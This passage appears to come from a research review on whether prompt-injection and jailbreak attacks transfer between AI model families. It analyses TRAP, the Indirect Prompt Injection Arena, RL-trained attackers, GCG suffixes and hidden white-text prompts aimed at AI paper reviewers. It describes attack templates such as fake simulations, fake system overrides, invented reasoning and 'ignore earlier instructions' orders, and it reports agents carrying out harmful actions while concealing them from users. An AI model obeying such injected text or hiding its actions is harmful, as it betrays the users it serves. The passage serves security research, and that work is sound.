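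An attack succeeds if the agent clicks the button or link, which leads to a site the attacker controls. Korgul and colleagues chose this measure to separate an agent's susceptibility from what it does afterwards. A click also takes less skill than a multi-step theft, and software can record it without a judge interpreting the agent's behaviour.

All six models faced all 630 cases in the same agent software. Of the 3,780 runs, 948 (about a quarter) ended in a click. The table shows the transfer rate from the model in each row to the model in each column, starting with the model that clicked least often. The last row shows how often each target failed across all 630 cases, which is the transfer rate we would expect if the models' failures were unrelated.

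| Source | GPT-5 | Llama 4 Maverick | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | – | 73.8% | 90.0% | 81.2% | 78.8% | 88.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 56.7% | – | 77.9% | 68.3% | 72.1% | 76.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56.2% | 63.3% | – | 69.5% | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.0% | 41.5% | 52.0% | – | 67.3% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% | 39.1% | 47.9% | 59.9% | – | 76.0% |
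| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.0% | 29.3% | 39.2% | 47.6% | 53.5% | – |
| All 630 cases | 13% | 17% | 20% | 27% | 30% | 43% |

Every transfer rate is well above the figure at the foot of its column.

### Comparing the overlap with chance

The size of the excess is easiest to see for one pair of models. Korgul and colleagues do not report the following calculation, but it uses their published figures. GPT-5 failed on 80 cases and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 128. Since 90% of the attacks that fooled GPT-5 also fooled Claude, the two models share 72 failures.

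| | Claude clicked | Claude did not click | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 clicked | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| GPT-5 did not click | 56 | 494 | 550 |
| Total | 128 | 502 | 630 |

If the failures were independent, the expected overlap would be 80 × 128 ÷ 630, or about 16 cases. The actual overlap is 4.4 times as large.

A correlation uses all four cells of the table. If N is the number of cases, a and b are the two models' failures, and s is the number they share, the correlation is

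(N × s − a × b) ÷ √(a × (N − a) × b × (N − b)).

The correlation between two models' failures is 0 when the failures are independent and 1 when both models fail on exactly the same cases. It is positive for all 15 pairs of models, ranging from 0.30 for DeepSeek-R1 and Llama to 0.66 for GPT-5 and Claude. On this benchmark, the same attacks work across model families more often than they would by chance.

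Researchers who compare image classifiers with people use a similar statistic called error consistency, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced. It takes the share of cases on which two systems agree, whether by both failing or by both succeeding, and corrects it for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

For GPT-5 and Claude, κ is 0.64. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) explains κ with a hypothetical in which one system copies another's answer with probability κ and otherwise answers at random with the same overall frequencies. Their error consistency would then be κ. This interpretation is only approximate for GPT-5 and Claude, because they don't fail equally often.

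Unequal failure rates also limit how high κ and the correlation can go. DeepSeek-R1 failed on 193 more cases than GPT-5, so their κ could not have exceeded 0.32 even if every attack that fooled GPT-5 had also fooled DeepSeek-R1. Their actual κ of 0.26 is close to that limit, so the low value does not by itself show that they have different weaknesses.

The same calculation gives little sign that models from one developer share weaknesses. GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 both come from OpenAI, yet their correlation is 0.46, lower than the correlation between GPT-5 and Claude. The ceiling is also lower for the OpenAI pair, at 0.62 against 0.76 for GPT-5 and Claude, but the OpenAI pair is further below its ceiling. In the Agent Red Teaming competition, however, models from the same developer had similar weaknesses. A single pair can't overturn that finding, and GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B may have less in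 common than two successive versions of Claude.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models also fail in similar ways on ordinary test questions. They often gave the same wrong answer, even when they came from different companies with no known connection, and accurate models agreed on their errors more than inaccurate ones did. A positive correlation in TRAP could therefore reflect a general similarity between language models rather than a specific weakness to manipulation.

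### Why the matrix is lopsided

Of the attacks that fooled GPT-5, 88.8% also fooled DeepSeek-R1, but only 26.0% of those that fooled DeepSeek-R1 also fooled GPT-5. On the benchmark's website, *Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul and colleagues call attacks that beat robust models such as GPT-5 "super-injections" and say they "almost always transfer to weaker models".

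Both percentages describe the same 71 cases. They make up 88.8% of GPT-5's 80 failures and 26.0% of DeepSeek-R1's 273. When every model faces every case, the two directions always differ by the ratio of the models' failure counts:

(transfer from A to B) ÷ (transfer from B to A) = (failures of B) ÷ (failures of A).

Here both sides equal 3.4. The asymmetry comes from how often each model failed, which is already in the last row of the matrix. In both directions, the overlap is about twice what chance would produce.

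In the matrix, DeepSeek-R1 also failed in all but nine of the cases where GPT-5 failed. As in the Agent Red Teaming competition, differences in the strength of the attacks and the resistance of the models are enough to explain this. TRAP did not develop its attacks against GPT-5 in particular, so "source" is only a label for whichever model comes first in the calculation. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena also found asymmetric transfer, but its participants wrote attacks for particular targets, so the direction of transfer may be more informative there.

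### Buttons and other common causes

Before attributing the overlap to the models, we need to check whether features of the cases explain it. One obvious candidate is buttons, which were involved in 77 of GPT-5's 80 failures and 113 of Claude's 128. Korgul and colleagues alternated between buttons and links from task to task, which implies nine tasks, or 315 cases, of each kind.

On that assumption, chance would produce 77 × 113 ÷ 315 = 27.6 shared failures among the button cases and about 0.1 among the links. This raises the expected overlap from 16 to 28 and lowers the ratio of actual to expected overlap from 4.4 to 2.6.

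The drop in the ratio exaggerates how much the adjustment reduces the effect. GPT-5 failed on only 80 cases, so with an expected overlap of 28 the ratio could be at most 2.9, whereas before the adjustment it could have reached 4.9. The correlation within the button cases alone is about the same as for all the cases. It is between 0.64 and 0.68, depending on how many of the three links that fooled GPT-5 also fooled Claude. The difference between buttons and links accounts for about 12 of the 56 shared failures beyond chance.

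Whether to remove the effect of buttons at all is also debatable. Korgul and colleagues suggest on their website that models associate buttons with steps that an interface requires. If so, a tendency to trust buttons is part of the models' shared weakness, and adjusting for it hides that part. An adjustment is easier to justify when a feature determines whether the agent encounters the attack.

Some of the variation in TRAP is probably of this second kind. In a separate experiment on the LinkedIn copy, Korgul and colleagues moved the hostile text around the site and tested three models. Text in the "About" section of a profile fooled them in 16 to 30% of cases, while text in a random post fooled them in at most 4%. The tasks sent the agent to that profile, so it had much more reason to read the "About" section than the random post.

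Because each task used either buttons or links, the button calculation can't separate the effect of the interface from that of the task. A controlled test on one email task shows that the interface matters. The same 35 texts fooled Claude 46% of the time with buttons and 6% with links, and the gap was about as wide for GPT-OSS-120B and wider for Gemini. But tasks probably differ for other reasons too. In another follow-up on one calendar task and one food-delivery task, the standard texts succeeded in 21 of 420 runs (5%), compared with 25% in the whole benchmark.

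Such differences between tasks could explain much more of the overlap than buttons do. Suppose that all the button failures of both GPT-5 and Claude came from the same four tasks, which have 140 cases in total. Chance would then produce about 62 shared failures, close to the actual 69 to 72. The models would be vulnerable on the same tasks, but hardly more likely than chance to fall for the same texts within a task. Ruling this out requires a breakdown of each model's failures by task.

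### Which persuasion methods worked on which model

The failures overlap, but Korgul and colleagues found that the models differed in which methods they were most vulnerable to. GPT-5 and Claude were most vulnerable to ready-made reasoning steps and invented examples of earlier compliance, which fits the high correlation between them. GPT-OSS-120B was most vulnerable to odd strings of characters added to the text. Gemini was broadly vulnerable to all three, and Llama's failures were spread evenly.

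Korgul and colleagues describe DeepSeek-R1's failures as coming almost entirely from ready-made reasoning steps, but this can't be true of the number of failures. Each of the five techniques appears in 126 cases, and DeepSeek-R1 failed on 273, so at least 147 of its failures, more than half, must have involved other techniques. DeepSeek-R1 may still have been most vulnerable to ready-made reasoning steps.

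Across all six models, success rates by technique ranged from 15%, for commands to ignore earlier instructions, to 31%, for odd strings of characters. The gap between buttons and links was wider, with success rates of about 39% for buttons and 11% for links. The technique therefore seems to have mattered less than how the page presented the click, or which tasks the buttons appeared in.

### Incompetence mistaken for robustness

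An agent that gets lost before it reaches the injected text, or can't operate the page, will not click the attacker's button, so a low failure rate doesn't by itself show that a model is robust. Llama 4 Maverick failed on only 17% of the cases, the second-lowest rate, but it completed only 22% of the tasks when there was no attack, compared with 89% for GPT-5 and 83% for Claude. Across all six models, 639 runs reached the 35-step limit after the agent had encountered the injected text.

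We can't correct Llama's rate by dividing 17 by 22, because an agent can click a button without being able to finish the task. Incompetence also doesn't explain every case in which Llama resisted. On the calendar task in the follow-up experiment, the standard texts never fooled it, but 8 of the 35 did after small changes to make them refer to the user's task, so it was evidently able to reach a hostile button or link and click it.

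A model's incompetence can distort its overlap with other models as well as its failure rate. Llama and GPT-5 shared 59 failures, which is 4.5 times the number expected by chance and the highest ratio for any pair. The two models may have similar weaknesses, or Llama may have reached the hostile text only on the simplest pages, where GPT-5 was likely to reach it too.

The problem is worse when success requires several steps. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tested web agents on copies of GitLab and Reddit, where the attacker's goals included deleting a project and changing the user's email address. The agents began to follow the attacker's instructions in 17 to 86% of cases, but achieved the attacker's goal in at most 17%. Hand-labelling of GPT-4o's actions showed that it often clicked irrelevant elements even when its written reasoning was directed at the attacker's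 goal. The paper calls this "security through incompetence". If every attack that diverts one model also diverts a second, but the second achieves the attacker's goal only one time in ten, a test that counts only achieved goals will report a transfer rate of about 10%.

*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), a paper on coding agents that act on the physical world, offers some evidence that this protection weakens as models become more capable. Attacks on GPT-6 Astra succeeded 72% of the time at its low reasoning setting and 94% at its high one. But these rates cover openly harmful requests as well as hostile content, and the rate for indirect injection alone varied much less between models and settings.

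Limits on time or money can make a model look robust, just as incompetence can. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate, 3.2%, but they warn against reading this as robustness because a cost limit cut its runs short. They ran nearly every model on the same tasks with and without attacks, which makes such problems easier to spot.

### What a good test needs

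A test of whether attacks transfer between model families should give every model the same texts in the same agent software. Otherwise, a difference between agents can look like a difference between models. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had succeeded in one simple agent and repeated them with the same models in two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 22% succeeded again. Some of that drop would probably occur in any repeat, because the attacks were chosen for having worked once. Some attacks may also have failed because the model couldn't use the new software well, since GPT-4o-mini completed only 14 to 21% of the users' tasks there.

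Repeating an attack on its source model shows how much transfer is possible. Gemini 2.5 Flash clicked a hostile link in one TRAP run and dismissed it as a distraction in another run with the same set-up. Korgul and colleagues ran the full benchmark only once. Three runs on 120 cases gave overall rates within three percentage points of each other, but different cases may have succeeded each time. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally fooled, many failed. If an attack works only half the time on its source model, a 40% success rate on another model is a drop of only ten percentage points.

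The source and target models must also get the same number of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a published comparison in which one jailbreak method had 392 chances per request and the other had one. In a transfer test, an attacker who makes hundreds of attempts on the source and one on the target will find that many attacks don't transfer, even if the two models are equally vulnerable.

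Chouldechova and colleagues also recommend checking judges separately for each model. In one of their examples, two models have the same true failure rate of 50% and a judge is 80% accurate on both, but it reports failure rates of 46% and 60% because it makes different kinds of error on each. If the wording of an attack leads a judge to record a false success on every model, the error will look like a shared weakness. TRAP avoids this problem by recording clicks.

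Control pages are also necessary. A clean page shows whether the agent can do the task, and a page with a plain button, without persuasive text, shows whether it would have clicked anyway. All 35 texts in TRAP contain both a persuasion principle and a manipulation technique, so the benchmark can compare these methods but can't show how much any of them increases clicks over a plain button.

Most importantly, the test must include attacks that failed on every model. If we kept only the 136 TRAP cases that fooled GPT-5, Claude or both, we would expect 80 × 128 ÷ 136, or about 75, to fool both. The 72 shared failures would then be slightly fewer than expected by chance, although nothing about the models had changed. Collections of winning attacks from competitions have a similar problem, since every attack in them has already beaten at least one model.

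## Attacks that carry over between companies' models, and attacks that do not

In TRAP, the same attacks worked across model families more often than expected by chance, but researchers had assembled those attacks from a fixed set of ingredients. People competing for a prize, who write whatever works, have often produced attacks that also work on other companies' models. Attacks that a program tunes to a single model, which can take hundreds of steps, have a more mixed record, and some hardly ever work outside that model's family.

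### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The largest test of human-written attacks is the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week public competition that Gray Swan AI held with a $40,000 prize pool. Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to fool 13 models from nine developers, and 8,648 attempts succeeded.

The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. In 18, the model used tools such as email or a shop's ordering system, in 15 it worked on software, and in 8 it operated a computer through its screen. Participants could write in one place that an outsider might control, such as a product review, a code comment or an advertisement. They saw the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to make the model take, which is more than most real attackers know. Four scenarios belonged to a trial round, so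 the published success rates cover the other 37.

Most attacks counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no hint of it. In one scenario, the attack had to make an agent sorting email mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A program checked the action, and a language model graded the answer.

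Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios and against Opus in 13. An attempt counted as a success only if the model both carried out the harmful action and concealed it, which widens the gap between the two success rates. Gemini carried out the action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about 53% of those cases. Opus concealed it in only 24% of its cases, which implies that it carried out the action in about 2% of attempts. Gemini therefore carried out the action roughly eight times as often as Opus, although its success rate was 17 times as high.

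### Rerunning the winning attacks

To test transfer, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of a model and a scenario, 2,679 in all. They ran each attack once on 15 models, the original 13 plus Gemini 3 Pro and a second version of Moonshot's Kimi K2. Models that can't read images received only the 2,449 attacks that didn't need images.

Of the whole collection, 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5, 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B. The results depended heavily on which model an attack had originally beaten:

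| Attacks that had beaten | Tried on | Share that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | Every other model | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (150 attacks) | Every other model | 12–69% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B (276 attacks) | Other vulnerable models | 25–64% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B (276 attacks) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B (276 attacks) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% |

At least 44% of the Opus attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 16% of all the attacks in the collection, even though nobody had written the Opus attacks to target Gemini 3 Pro.

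A transfer rate of 44% is high given how unreliable the attacks were when repeated on the models they had first worked on. Half or more worked again on the Claude and GPT models, and on several weaker models. That unreliability can't explain why Qwen's attacks failed on Opus, because even at a 5% success rate, about 14 of those 276 attacks would have worked.

Participants' reuse of attacks may have inflated the transfer from Opus. The organisers removed duplicates only within the same model and scenario, so a text that had already succeeded against both Qwen and Opus could be collected as an Opus attack and then counted as transferring to Qwen. But such reuse would also have raised the success rate on Opus of attacks collected against Qwen, which makes the observed rate of 0% more striking.

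There are also few Opus attacks. The lowest transfer rate, 44%, corresponds to about 19 successes out of 44. The attacks came from at most 13 scenarios, and the 50 most active participants produced about 88% of the activity in the competition, so a few people's favourite methods could account for much of the result.

### One template in 21 scenarios

A universal attack is one template that works on many tasks and several model families with minimal changes. To find such templates, Dziemian and colleagues converted each winning text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then linked texts with very similar lists. Five groups of near-identical texts each covered at least three scenarios.

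| Kind of template | Scenarios | Models | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presents the situation as a simulation with its own controls | 21 | 9 | 63 |
| Imitates a formal document that replaces the usual rules | 8 | 5 | 11 |
| Uses visual formatting to present rules as high priority | 7 | 6 | 18 |
| Assigns the model an invented ethical mode | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Opens with harmless material and then adds commands | 3 | 9 | 19 |

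The simulation template is the best evidence that one piece of text can exploit several companies' models. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that it works because of something the major models share, "such as instruction following training". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) contributed to the analysis. Its summary, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, is more cautious and presents a shared weakness in following instructions only as a possible explanation.

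The 63 successful simulation attacks span 21 scenarios and nine models, but they cover at most a third of the 189 possible pairings of scenario and model. The groups contain only successes, so they don't show how often each template failed. One person wrote all 63 simulation attacks, and one person wrote each of the next three groups. Nine people wrote the last group, which covered only three scenarios.

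The five groups together contain 117 attacks, about 4% of the collection, so near-identical wording that works almost anywhere was uncommon. The other attacks may still share a strategy, since texts with different wording can rely on the same trick.

### Shared training or separate recipes

Dziemian and colleagues also argue that robustness depends more on a model's family and training than on its capability. They compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85%, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on one and 4.8% on the other. Across all 13 models, the more capable ones were somewhat harder to fool, but the correlation between capability and attack success (−0.31) was not statistically significant.

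The correlation of −0.31 is weak evidence that capability doesn't matter. With only 13 models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the relationship could still be strong. Within families, the more capable models resisted attacks better. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% on Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% on Haiku 4.5. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was also more capable and more robust than Nova 1 Premier.

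All the models could share a weakness even if some families resist attacks better than others. Training a model to follow instructions could incline it to obey text on a web page, and each developer's safety training could then suppress that inclination to a different degree. This would explain both why attacks carry over at all and why how often they do depends on the model family.

The Arena gives better support to the part about families. It measured large differences between developers, although it couldn't identify which part of their training was responsible. The part about a shared inclination is harder to test because all 13 models had been trained to follow instructions, so there was no model without that training to compare them with. The lopsided transfer doesn't settle the matter either, since differences in attack strength and model resistance could produce it, as in TRAP. In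 their conclusion, Dziemian and colleagues read the pattern as a sign of "qualitatively different failure modes" in strong and weak models, which fits poorly with a single shared weakness.

The breakdown by strategy suggests that only some attacks carry over between companies' models. Invented reasoning, written to look like the model's own thoughts, was among the three most successful strategies against GPT models, Claude models and models with downloadable weights. Fake markers separating one message from the next did particularly well against GPT and Claude, while the downloadable models were more susceptible to other strategies.

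Invented reasoning may have succeeded partly because the organisers switched off thinking, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, for ten of the 13 models. A model that writes its own reasoning might be more or less easily led by someone else's, and the competition couldn't show which.

The only direct comparison is between two versions of Kimi K2. In the transfer test, 30% of attacks worked on the thinking version and 35% on the version without thinking. The thinking version's true advantage may be larger than five points, because the collection included 211 attacks that participants had already used successfully against it and none chosen for succeeding against the other version. But Moonshot released the thinking version as a separate model, so its additional training, rather than its written reasoning, could explain the difference.

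### An attacker trained on one model and tried on others

Rerunning a fixed text tests whether that text transfers, but *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a way of writing attacks transfers. The attacker was a small Qwen language model trained with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. It wrote an injection for a given task and received a reward if the target model carried out the attacker's goal.

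This training fails at the start against a strong target, because no attempt earns a reward and the attacker has no success to learn from. Yin and colleagues therefore trained it against progressively harder OpenAI models, starting with GPT-5-nano, then GPT-5.6-Luna, then GPT-5.6-Terra. They then tested the trained attacker on models it had not been trained against, using AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 test cases in which an agent uses code repositories, shops and everyday services.

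| Target model | Developer | Success per attempt | Cases beaten within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra (last training target) | OpenAI | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | OpenAI | 2.9% | 7.3% |
| GPT-6-Luna | OpenAI | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | Meta | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3-flash | Z.ai | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | Google | 6.6% | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | DeepSeek | 71.4% | 95.4% |
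| Qwen3.6-27B with an added defence | Alibaba | 49.0% | 87.1% |

Before training, the same attacker succeeded in none of the cases on five of the six models in Yin and colleagues' main transfer test, and in 0.2% of the cases on Muse-Spark-1.2, so these targets were not simply easy to fool. The attacker's instructions described the user's task, the attacker's goal and where the text would appear, but they didn't name the target, so the attacker could not tailor its text to Google's model or Meta's. What it had learned from OpenAI's models worked on theirs too.

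How well each model resisted attacks mattered more here than which company made it. The attacker did worse on GPT-5.6-Sol, a close relative of its training target, than on any other company's model in the table. Training on weak models also failed to prepare it for strong ones from the same company, which repeats the Arena's pattern within one model family. After training on GPT-5-nano alone, it failed in all 1,800 attempts on GPT-5.6-Terra. An attacker trained first on GPT-4o-mini and then on GPT-5.6-Luna succeeded in only 1.4% of cases on Luna, while one that started with GPT-5-nano instead succeeded in 87.5%.

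How well the attacker's skill carried over also depended on the task. It had trained only on AgentDyn's code-repository tasks, and against GPT-6-Luna it succeeded on 80% of those within ten attempts but on only 15% of the shopping tasks. Yin and colleagues tested no Claude model, and several of the models they did test were the smaller, cheaper versions in their families.

### Prompts aimed at AI reviewers

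Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Give a Positive Review Only*, studied hidden text in scientific papers. Some authors have put instructions in their papers as white text on a white page, where a human reader won't notice them but a program that extracts the text will pass them to an AI reviewer. Zhou and colleagues asked models to score 100 submissions to a machine-learning conference on a scale of 1 to 10.

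They started with a fixed instruction copied from a real manuscript. A language model then rewrote it for up to three rounds, using each round's review to try to raise the score. Finally, they took the best instruction tuned on each reviewer and tested it on the other two. The table shows average scores, including those for the original instruction.

| Reviewer | No attack | Untuned | Tuned on Gemini | Tuned on DeepSeek | Tuned on GPT-5 |
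|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.03 | 8.94 | 10.00 | 8.82 | 9.12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7.06 | 9.86 | 9.84 | 10.00 | 9.78 |
| GPT-5 | 5.73 | 5.93 | 6.77 | 5.88 | 7.96 |

Zhou and colleagues compare the scores of attacked papers with those of clean papers. By that measure, the instruction tuned on GPT-5 transferred well, raising scores by more than two points with both other reviewers. The one tuned on DeepSeek raised scores by 1.79 points with Gemini but only 0.15 with GPT-5.

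The untuned instruction had already raised Gemini's score to 8.94 and DeepSeek's to 9.86, so tuning on another company's model added almost nothing for those two reviewers. DeepSeek's scores were so close to the maximum that no attack could have raised them much, but Gemini's had room to rise. The only clear case of tuning carrying over was from Gemini to GPT-5, where it added 0.84 points to the untuned result.

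In the same experiment, one addition to an attack made it much stronger on one company's model and much weaker on another's, which is hard to explain if attacks differ only in strength. A short text telling the model it ought to recommend acceptance raised GPT-5's score by 0.82 points and DeepSeek's by 0.92. Zhou and colleagues also tried a version that began with an order to ignore all earlier instructions and a demand for a positive review. This raised DeepSeek's score by 2.80 points but GPT-5's by only 0.20. Zhou and colleagues think OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to recognise such orders, so the order helped it detect the attack. They inferred this from the scores and had no access to the training, but it fits the idea that the models share an inclination to obey, which developers have suppressed in different ways.

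### Suffixes and images

The clearest failures to transfer involve attacks that a program tunes character by character. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues, introduced one such method, called GCG. GCG adds a suffix, a string of text, to a request that the model would normally refuse. It uses the model's internal calculations to estimate which replacements in the suffix would make a compliant answer more likely, keeps the best one and repeats. The result usually looks like gibberish. Zou and colleagues reported that suffixes tuned on open models also worked on commercial chatbots from several companies.

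The 2024 paper *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* disputed this, finding that such suffixes transferred inconsistently between open models. Both papers concern jailbreaks. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* applied the method to prompt injection, placing the tuned text on both sides of a readable command. Its transfer test used a small Qwen model as the source and covered 20 combinations of task and goal.

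Text tuned separately for each combination succeeded in 61% of runs on the source model, 22 to 25% on three larger Qwen models, and less than 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Text tuned for many tasks at once did somewhat better, succeeding in 22 to 36% of runs on the larger Qwen models and 7.7% on Gemini, but still less than 2% on the other three.

The researchers conclude that differences in architecture and training, more than size, stop these attacks from crossing between model families. But every model they tested from outside the Qwen family was also a well-defended commercial model. Even readable attacks that a program refined directly against GPT-5 succeeded in less than 5% of runs, so an attack borrowed from a small Qwen model had little chance of working. The experiment didn't include a poorly defended model from another company, which would help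 separate the effect of family from the effect of robustness.

The results also don't show how much of the success within the Qwen family came from the tuned characters. The larger Qwen models may have been following the readable command that each attack contained. On the small Qwen model, the command alone worked about a quarter of the time in one of the four groups of tasks.

Other automated methods produce suffixes that work across different companies' models, but inconsistently. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model to write suffixes that worked on GPT-5-nano. They tested these suffixes on other models using two sets of tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, banking, travel and messaging.

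| Target model | 16 banking tasks, one goal | 8 varied combinations of task and goal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 7.9% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% | 55.8% |

The choice of tasks can greatly affect whether an attack seems limited to one company's models. The banking tasks alone would suggest that the suffixes do not transfer well between OpenAI's models and Google's. In the varied set, however, they worked better on Gemini 2.5 Flash than on any OpenAI model, including GPT-5-nano itself, where they succeeded only 10% of the time. Eight combinations are too few to estimate a transfer rate precisely.

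As in the Arena, how well jailbreaks carried over between reasoning models depended more on how resistant the source and target were than on which company made them. *Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that attacks carried over well between Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max and DeepSeek R1. Attacks from Qwen2.5-Max were much less effective on OpenAI's o4-mini, where the success rate fell to 40% on one set of questions, while attacks from o4-mini transferred better to Qwen2.5-Max.

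Images tuned to attack a model have so far transferred worst of all. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, a 2024 paper, describes attempts to alter an image's pixels so that a model that reads both images and text would answer harmful requests. The altered images worked on the models used for the tuning and had little or no effect on others. This result applies to invisible patterns in the pixels, not to screenshots with readable text, which a model can process much like any other text.

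*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found strong evidence that pixel changes tuned to make one image classifier mislabel a picture also fool other classifiers. When the researchers instead altered a classifier's internal representation of the picture, the same alteration had little or no effect on other classifiers.

### What the transferable attacks look like

Attacks that succeed against well-defended models tend to make sense as part of the user's task. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* compares the readable attacks that its program found for different models. False claims of authority were often enough against the small Qwen model, and a fake system override message could work on the first try. GPT-5 mostly ignored such messages. The attacks that worked on it looked like ordinary document contents, such as payment details on a bill, or presented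 the harmful action as a step the agent had to complete before it could help the user.

The attacker that Yin and colleagues trained went through a similar change. After training on GPT-4o-mini, it wrote orders in capital letters that cancelled the user's task. After training on GPT-5-nano, it kept the task and added the attacker's goal as a required first step, though it still threatened failure if the agent disobeyed. By the end of its training on GPT-5.6-Terra, it had dropped most of the threats and restated the user's request with one more item added. Yin and colleagues illustrate this with a single case. Nothing in the attacker's instructions had suggested the approach, which emerged because it earned rewards. The attacker that used it went on to fool models from five other companies.

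By contrast, gibberish tuned on one model has worked mainly on related models, and blunt orders have worked mainly on models with weak defences. There are exceptions. The Arena's simulation template relies on false authority but still worked on nine models. In TRAP, odd strings of characters had the highest success rate of any technique, although a readable persuasive message accompanied them.

The evidence that attacks transfer is most limited for the strongest current models. None of these experiments included Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust OpenAI model that Yin and colleagues tested, resisted the trained attacker in 93% of cases, even when the attacker had ten attempts at each case.

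## Similar internal representations as a cause of transfer

TRAP and the Arena support claim 2, that the same attacks work across model families more often than by chance. Claim 3 is that a property common to the models explains this, and one candidate is the way they encode text. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and at each layer it encodes every token as a list of numbers, called the token's internal representation. If two models encode text in similar ways, an attack that exploits one model's encoding might also work on the other.

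### Theories from image classifiers

Researchers had earlier tried to explain why attacks transfer between image classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2015 that classifiers behave almost linearly, so thousands of imperceptible changes to pixels can add up to a wrong answer. Classifiers that learn the same task learn similar functions, so the same changes mislead them. Tramèr and colleagues (2017) found that the directions in which a picture must change to fool different classifiers partly overlap. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) attributed transfer to the data. Pictures contain patterns that predict the right label but that a slight change can destroy, and different models tend to learn the same patterns.

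If language models behave almost linearly, attacks tuned on one model should transfer widely to others. If the directions in which models are vulnerable only partly overlap, only some attacks should transfer. If the weaknesses come from fragile patterns in the training data, models trained on the same text should share more of them than models trained on different text. These are loose extrapolations, because the theories concern small numerical changes to pixels, while an attacker on the web has to work with whole words or characters.

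There is also a reason to doubt that models need similar representations for attacks to transfer. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* considers a simple network whose output is w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the internal representation of the input x and w is a list of weights. A second network scrambles the representation with an invertible matrix Q and adjusts its weights to compensate:

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x).

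The two networks give the same output for every input, so any change to the input harms both equally, even if the numbers inside them are very different. A hostile web page is a change to the input, so the same page could mislead two models that are alike only in their behavior.

The paper also attacked representations directly by tuning "soft prompts", lists of numbers fed into a model in place of words. These almost always failed to transfer between independently developed models, but they transferred between fine-tuned versions of one Llama model, whose representations were nearly identical. Someone posting a comment on a website can't insert such numbers, so this result has little direct bearing on web agents.

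### Measuring whether two models encode text alike

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested the idea on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and another model scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request).

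They define a jailbreak's strength on a model as the average of the ten scores, and its success as the highest. A jailbreak that scores 0 nine times and 0.9 once has a strength of 0.09 and a success of 0.9. The distinction matters because for nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1.

Comparing the representations directly is difficult, because different models use lists of different lengths and the numbers have no common meaning. Angell and colleagues instead compared which prompts each model places close together. They gave every model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the representation of each prompt's last token, about 80% of the way through the layers. For each prompt, they then found the 100 others with the nearest representations. The similarity of two models is

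(neighbour links that both models have) ÷ (neighbour links that at least one model has).

Here is a small example with four prompts and one neighbour each:

| Prompt | Nearest prompt in model A | Nearest prompt in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | Soup recipe | Soup recipe |
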